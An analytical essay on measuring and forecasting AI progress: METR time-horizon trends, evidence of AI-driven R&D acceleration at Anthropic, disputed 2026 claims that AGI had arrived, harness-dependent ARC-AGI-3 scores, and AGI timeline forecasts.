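Later work partly supported both sides. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then began to rise, even with smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in smaller models, which sometimes let them predict when larger models would acquire it. So the scoring exaggerated many jumps, but some abilities do have a threshold. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since an invoice with one wrong digit is useless to a customer who needs a correct one.

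Totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up when only the mix of their parts changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company having to grow faster than before.

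### The time horizon

Percentages on a test are a poor way to look for jumps over many years, because models eventually reach 100. The evaluation group METR therefore measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

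1. Experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. Models usually finish much sooner than people, so the horizon is not how long the model works.

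In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, found faster doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

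So the trend has become steeper since 2019, but the latest figure is no faster than the 89 days that METR measured in January. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Long tasks are also hard to time. In the January version, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that METR added to test judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success,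 the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

A jump on this measure would have to equal ten years of progress at the old rate to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. At one doubling every seven months, that is about 17 doublings, which would take a model from a week of human work to more than 2,500 years of it in a single release. Because AI progresses so quickly, an advance far too small to qualify could still change the world suddenly, so the absence of ten-year jumps in AI is less reassuring than it sounds.

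### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

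The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

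Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An index of benchmark scores may also rank models correctly without measuring how much better one is than another. If so, "twice as fast" partly reflects the design of the index.

Even if METR is right, this is an acceleration and not yet a discontinuity. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, models are about 11 months ahead of the old trend, a lead built up over several releases. AI Impacts' lower threshold for a discontinuity is a jump of ten years. The most striking single step was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which made it about five months early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models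 alone could suggest one step at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace. He argues that the data show a steeper slope instead when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

The acceleration matters more if it feeds on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In simplified form, the reasoning is:

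1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each contributes half, doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means tripling the algorithmic part, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.
2. Better algorithms require both research labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays on trend, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour.
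3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour.

Cotra estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, and staff there informally report a factor of about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The same arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt. Doubling the pace again would mean raising the algorithmic part from 3 to 7, since 1 + 7 is twice 1 + 3. That would take 49 times the original labour, more than five times what the first doubling needed, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Because each doubling needs so much more labour, AI's contribution would have to grow extremely quickly to produce an explosion.

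AI models might speed up AI research enough to make progress jump. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Three such gains in a year would multiply effective labour nearly sixfold, roughly enough to double the pace of progress again. But this was one task with a clear measure of success, and METR's results on judgement suggest that models help less with deciding what to research.

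Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

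### What would tell the two views apart

METR's finding fits both the gradual and the abrupt view. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, thinks AI that is fairly good at research will speed research up before AI that is excellent at it arrives. But an intelligence explosion would also begin with a modest acceleration, so observing a modest acceleration does not show whether an explosion will follow.

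The doubling times are more informative. If the time horizon on tasks that people had timed went from doubling every 3.6 months to every two months and then every month, returns on reinvestment would look high. Steady doubling would suggest that new ideas were getting harder to find, cancelling out the extra help. The evidence would be clearest if a developer's computing power stayed fixed for a year, because any continued acceleration would have to come from better research rather than more chips.

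If someone found a missing insight, by contrast, one model would do far better than its predecessors on many unrelated tests, including ones that give partial credit, without a matching increase in computing power. Rivals with as many chips could not catch up until they learned the method. Christiano's view would be hard to defend if nobody could find a weaker version of that model from a year or two earlier that was already useful for the same work.

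METR's judgement tasks could provide such a test. None of the evaluations that models designed in 2026 were useful to its staff. If a tenth are useful in one later round and a third in the next, the earlier models will look like the slightly worse versions that Christiano expects. If the share goes from none to nearly all in one release, that will support the abrupt view, provided that the graders also record how close earlier attempts came. Without that record, the jump could hide steady improvement, as it did with planes, which had been getting better for years before one first crossed the Atlantic in 1919.

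## Whether anyone could tell that the line had been crossed

When Alcock and Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919, nobody disputed that a plane had crossed the Atlantic. Human-level machine performance would be a similar milestone if its arrival were as clear to informed people, whether it came suddenly or gradually. Researchers and companies have tried to define such a line through a famous test, a contract, an argument in a leading journal and announcements to the press, so there is now some evidence of what happens when someone says that machines have crossed it.

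### A pass in the Turing test

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a version of Turing's imitation game. The interrogators, who were undergraduates and paid online participants, each exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, which, as Johnson points out, is much more often than they picked the actual people.

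The instructions to the model made a big difference. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this persona, interrogators picked it as the human only 36 percent of the time. That still met Turing's standard, because they were right 64 percent of the time and he had allowed up to 70. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored fairly close to this, at 23 percent.

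The result changed few minds about AGI. OpenAI had built the model but did not announce that AGI had arrived. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined question with a practical test, but agreed with the interviewer that the definition of AGI was still unsettled.

People had good reason to be unimpressed, because many of the interrogators made small talk, and five minutes of that reveals very little about whether a machine could do an accountant's job. This counts against Turing's game as a milestone, but a better test might still serve as one.

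### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft and OpenAI had a stronger reason than most to agree on a line, because a lot of money depended on it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI used the definition in its charter, which is based on economically valuable work. It could therefore cut off Microsoft's access to later technology by deciding that a vague condition had been met. The reported definition based on $100 billion in profits would have been easier to check, but it measured commercial success rather than what a machine could do.

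On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe how they would decide.

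In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the procedure for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they dropped the link between AGI and the payments, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Under the terms of 27 April, the revenue share runs until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs until 2032.

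This history suggests that neither company expected an event obvious enough to settle a payment, since they would then hardly have needed a panel. But it doesn't show that the panel would have failed. Courts regularly decide vague questions, such as whether a driver was careless, and a panel could have chosen a date even if no clear event marked one. Fixed dates are also easier to plan around. The panel never had to rule, so nobody knows whether its members would have agreed or whether anyone else would have accepted their answer.

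### The argument that AGI is already here

While the panel was still part of the contract, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. They began from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that there is "no 'bright line' test" and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think this matters little, because people recognize clear cases without exact boundaries. A person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

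1. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. A fair comparison judges machines by the same kind of evidence.
3. That evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as an olympiad gold medal or doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve.
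4. The best language models have reached the first two tiers, and people credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this.
5. So these models have general intelligence.

They also answer several objections. One is that models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can be as good as one who took a single year. Another is that models mostly act only when asked, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and an oracle that answered every question correctly would count as intelligent.

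The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that outputs alone cannot establish intelligence. A big enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. That doesn't matter to human-level performance, which concerns only what a machine can do, but Maudlin's other example does. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that skilled people have been filling the shops with imitations. Likewise, when a person passes a law exam, we can infer a good deal about their other abilities because we know what people are like, but we can infer much less about untested tasks when the exam is passed by a machine whose abilities are uneven.

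Daniel Story found a problem in how Chen and colleagues use their own definition of AGI. They define it by comparison with human abilities, yet they call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. If those tasks count, a disembodied system fails at them however clever it is, and if they don't, Chen and colleagues need a reason for leaving them out.

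Another commenter, Will Conner, thought the appeal to the Oracle of Delphi was too quick. He considers it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals when circumstances change. This ability also affects performance, since a good employee often notices a problem that nobody has asked about.

The first reply to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, was that this had been true for more than two years. The second was "No, of course not". The blog's editor then asked for arguments. One later commenter set the bar at peak human intelligence, which Chen and colleagues consider an unfair demand. Another asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, arguing that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one conversation with GPT-5 from the next. That commenter concluded that a language model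 isn't a definite enough thing to be intelligent at all. This goes too far, since a firm can specify exactly which version it is buying. But it matters which system people are judging, as the next claims of AGI showed.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He expected that in a couple of years, people would date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according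 to a report that Siegler quotes. Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, with a large revenue stream at stake, but by September 2026 declaring AGI no longer had those consequences.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. According to Huxiu, the sentences around this claim were about the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems that OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 more chips that would soon come online. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

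The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents researchers in the field, also said that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It compared Astra with a long list of proposed criteria. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Astra's results on tests of agents and difficult questions were mixed, including 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

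The society also warned against adding together what different systems can do. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. If one model proves theorems and another does tax returns, a company may have impressive technology but no single machine that does both.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared Brockman's claim with the definition in OpenAI's charter, but OpenAI published little that would show whether Astra met that definition. An October 2026 EconoTimes report notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks from dozens of occupations. GDPval was the obvious test to start with, though it would not have settled the matter, because doing separate tasks well is different from holding a job.

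Financial markets took little notice. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect the approach of explosive growth to show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. A standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. Investors evidently weren't expecting growth like that. This is a reason to doubt the more excited claims, but it doesn't show that Astra fell short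 of human level. Investors may have doubted that Astra had reached human level, or accepted that it had and expected firms to adopt the technology slowly.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI highlighted Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness.

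The games come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to try things, watch what changes, work out the rules and then finish each level in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. For each level, it compares the number of actions a model takes with the median among the people who completed it.

Astra's weights were the same in both tests. But a model keeps nothing from one request to the next except what the harness sends back to it. With the standard harness, a turn goes roughly like this:

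1. The harness sends the model the state of the game and any notes the model chose to keep.
2. The model reasons about the game, chooses an action and updates its notes.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning available for the next request. It also condenses the conversation when it gets long. Playing with the standard harness is a bit like an investigation in which a new detective takes over after every interview, with only the last detective's notes.

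ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. On the runs that succeeded in both, the adapter used about half as much text and was more than three times as fast. This is what we would expect if the model had to work out the same things again whenever it lost its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

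Sol's score of 7.8 percent came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent instead.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for judging human-level performance, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and an employer would use whichever set-up worked best. Still, if 90 percent on this test counted as AGI, the same model on the same day would have qualified under one set-up but not the other.

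With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. People were still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, which at ARC Prize's rates would pay human testers for more than 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains.

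ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. The test is no longer useful for ranking the best models when they use their own harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 percent with an adapter, and that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, using software that runs offline.

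### Ten tasks and a deadline

On the day Astra launched, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, proposed a different standard. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and said he would like to see whether it could make progress on any of ten tasks he had bet on in December 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

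The bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They divide the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
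- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most capable people:** produce Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Using a separate system for each task would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges have to decide what is feasible at a modest cost, which might mean $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

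This is a much better test than Turing's, because two people who disagree about AI chose it together and gave it a deadline. But the threshold is so high that a machine could do most office jobs and still fail. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a machine needs at least two from the last group to win. No human is known to have done all six and also written a Pulitzer-level book and made a Nobel-level discovery.

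The boundaries are also less exact than a count of eight makes them seem. The Riemann proof is surely at the level of a great discovery, but Claude had months of expert guidance, and someone could object that the task asks for a *scientific* discovery, not a mathematical one. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence about learning new games, though commercial video games are far more complicated. Marcus and Brundage leave such cases to the judges' broad discretion, so the date of the verdict may depend more on when a few people made up their minds than on when machines changed.

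### What the dispute is evidence of

The arguments about Astra might be continuing because no observable event could ever end them, as the no-milestone view implies, or because machines have not yet reached human level. In 1910 people could have argued at length about whether planes were as good as ocean liners, but that would have been no reason to think nobody would notice the first plane to cross an ocean.

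Much of the present disagreement is about facts. Marcus doubts that Astra's skill at puzzles is robust, and expects it to have many problems with open-ended work. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. In Epoch AI's November test, no model did a single task to the standard the group expects of its staff. As long as critics can point to ordinary work that machines do badly, there would be a dispute whether or not a milestone lay ahead, so the dispute over Astra is weak evidence that no such milestone exists.

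Disagreement among people who think AGI has already arrived is more informative, because they can't attribute it to the machines' failures. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with language models, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced it in a 2023 essay. Chen and colleagues made their case in February 2026 from expert-level results, and Brockman points to about September. These dates span roughly three years of progress that all of them could observe. Such a spread is expected on the no-milestone view, but if they are all wrong, we can learn little from their dates about when machines will reach AGI.

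Better evidence will come from how critics respond as machines improve. Suppose models begin to meet employers' standards on nearly every kind of office work. If critics who now cite failures at such work accept that machines have reached human level in it, then machines simply hadn't crossed the line yet in 2026. But if they refuse and can't name anything machines do worse than people, the dispute was always partly about something other than performance.

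An agreed contest could also create a milestone. Chess programs had been getting better for decades when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but people still remember that match as the moment machines overtook them. Both sides had accepted the rules beforehand, and a champion's defeat was hard to explain away. The Marcus–Brundage bet could become a similar milestone if a machine does eight tasks and Marcus and other sceptics accept the result. Turing's game is a less encouraging precedent, since a machine passed it and hardly anyone changed their mind.

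The most direct test can be run only once nearly everyone agrees that machines do most cognitive work as well as people. Researchers could then ask people separately when machines reached that level. There was a milestone if most of them name the same model or the same few months, even if few recognized it at the time, but not if their answers range over several years. Brockman has more or less predicted that they will name Astra.

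## Why the date is hard to forecast

If people end up naming Astra as the first machine to reach human level, the milestone will have come about 40 years later than one founder of AI predicted in 1965 and about 20 years earlier than the typical AI researcher predicted in 2023. Forecasters will then have missed in both directions, so nobody can correct a new forecast just by adding or subtracting a couple of decades.

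### Predictions since 1950

In 1950, Turing thought a computer would play his imitation game well in about fifty years. He calculated that sixty programmers could write the program in that time if each produced a thousand binary digits a day and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". A program passed a version of the game in 2025, about 25 years late. His hardware forecast was good, since by 2000 ordinary home computers had roughly the storage he wanted. But he couldn't know how long people would take to work out what the program should be, and most of the early attempts were discarded.

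In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine able to read Shakespeare and grease a car was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. These predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, and they may not represent what most researchers thought. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

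In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that no column recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than on a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction,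 and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of person:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists were more likely to choose that work.

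Forecasts that always put human-level AI about 20 years away can still be sound. Suppose it has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, as it might if it depended on a lucky discovery. Each year until it arrives, the chance that it will arrive within the next 20 years is about 50 percent, and a forecaster can correctly say so. After 60 years without it, though, the forecaster should start to doubt the 3.4 percent estimate, because the chance of waiting that long would be only one in eight.

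Later researchers ran large surveys instead of collecting public statements. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts were 2047 for machines being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation. The same questions had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. The first date moved 13 years closer in one year and the second moved 48, but they were still 69 years apart, even though they describe nearly the same event.

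### The dates given in 2026

In 2026, prominent forecasters gave dates from 2027 to 2050. The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records at predicting world events, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner. The site Digg reported that Legg, his co-founder, updated his estimate on 25 November.

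The AI Futures Project and the investor Nathan Benaich both name 2027. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the project's latest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not say what AGI means.

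| Forecaster | What will arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* (October) | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg (November) | "Minimal AGI", which does the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% chance before 2028 (provisional) |
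| Hassabis (October) | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Superforecasters (June) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts (June) | The same | Median 2050 |

Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the panel's median estimates were a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median expert gave arrival this century an 80 percent chance, which lowers the overall chances to 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Interpolating between these puts the 50 percent point at about 2057 rather than 2050.

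Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Legg's minimal AGI, for example, is a much lower standard than the panel's. But forecasts differ even when the standards are similar. Hassabis wants a system that could work out general relativity if trained only on what people knew in 1911. Legg expects "full AGI", a similar standard, three to six years after minimal AGI, so between about 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027. The two men, who founded the same company, are therefore a few years apart.

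The AI Futures Project's standard of beating top experts is in most respects higher than the panel's, yet the group sees a substantial chance that it will be met more than twenty years sooner. This is partly because the group assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas the panel had to allow for wars, bans and recessions. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even so, the two groups clearly have different expectations as well as different definitions.

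### What the question asks

Each condition in the panel's definition could delay the date. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. It must also beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A machine that did so in 99 occupations out of 100 would still fail, as would one that succeeded in all 100 but that its developer kept for internal use. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report gives a different definition, under which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require the AI to meet it in every occupation.

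The prediction resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so panelists have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the machines' abilities. Because the threshold for AGI is vague, those opinions may lag behind the machines' abilities by years.

A forecast date for AGI is less useful if the term is left undefined. Benaich's team grades its own predictions every autumn, and Lee reports two hits, five partial hits and three misses among last year's ten. One of the misses was about AI agents that shop for people, and one of its thresholds was 5 percent of large retailers' online sales. Agents did start shopping, but they didn't reach that share. Lee considers this the most useful of the ten predictions, because readers could see from its failure how small the change still was. "AGI 2027" can't fail in that way, because it doesn't define AGI. Lee concedes that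 leaving the term undefined might be more honest, since any definition largely determines the answer. But Benaich could have given two or three definitions and a date for each.

The wording of a question matters even when the definition stays the same. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave later dates when asked how likely an event was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, misreported the answers to one question. The institute had asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, then reported those shares as probabilities. A panelist could be certain that 60 percent of colleagues would pick "moderate progress" without giving moderate progress a 60 percent chance. The institute revised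 the report after readers objected.

### Extending a trend line

Many short forecasts extend the trend in the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours today. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait for a target is

months = *d* × log₂(target ÷ 8)

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
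|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 4.4 | About 18 months | About 31 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 11.3 | About 45 months | About 79 months |

Both doubling times are realistic, since METR has measured rates close to each over different periods. Starting from December 2026, the model reaches a work-month in the first half of 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in mid-2029 if it doubles every seven. It reaches ten work-years in 2030 or 2033. The gap between the two dates grows from 13 months to nearly three years only because the second target is further away. An error in today's horizon matters much less. If that horizon is really four hours, each target is one doubling further off, which adds four or seven months.

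The table is also based on a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the model reaches ten work-years in 28 months instead of 45. If each takes 10 percent more time, it reaches ten work-years in 77 months. A 10 percent change per doubling would be hard to notice in the first few doublings.

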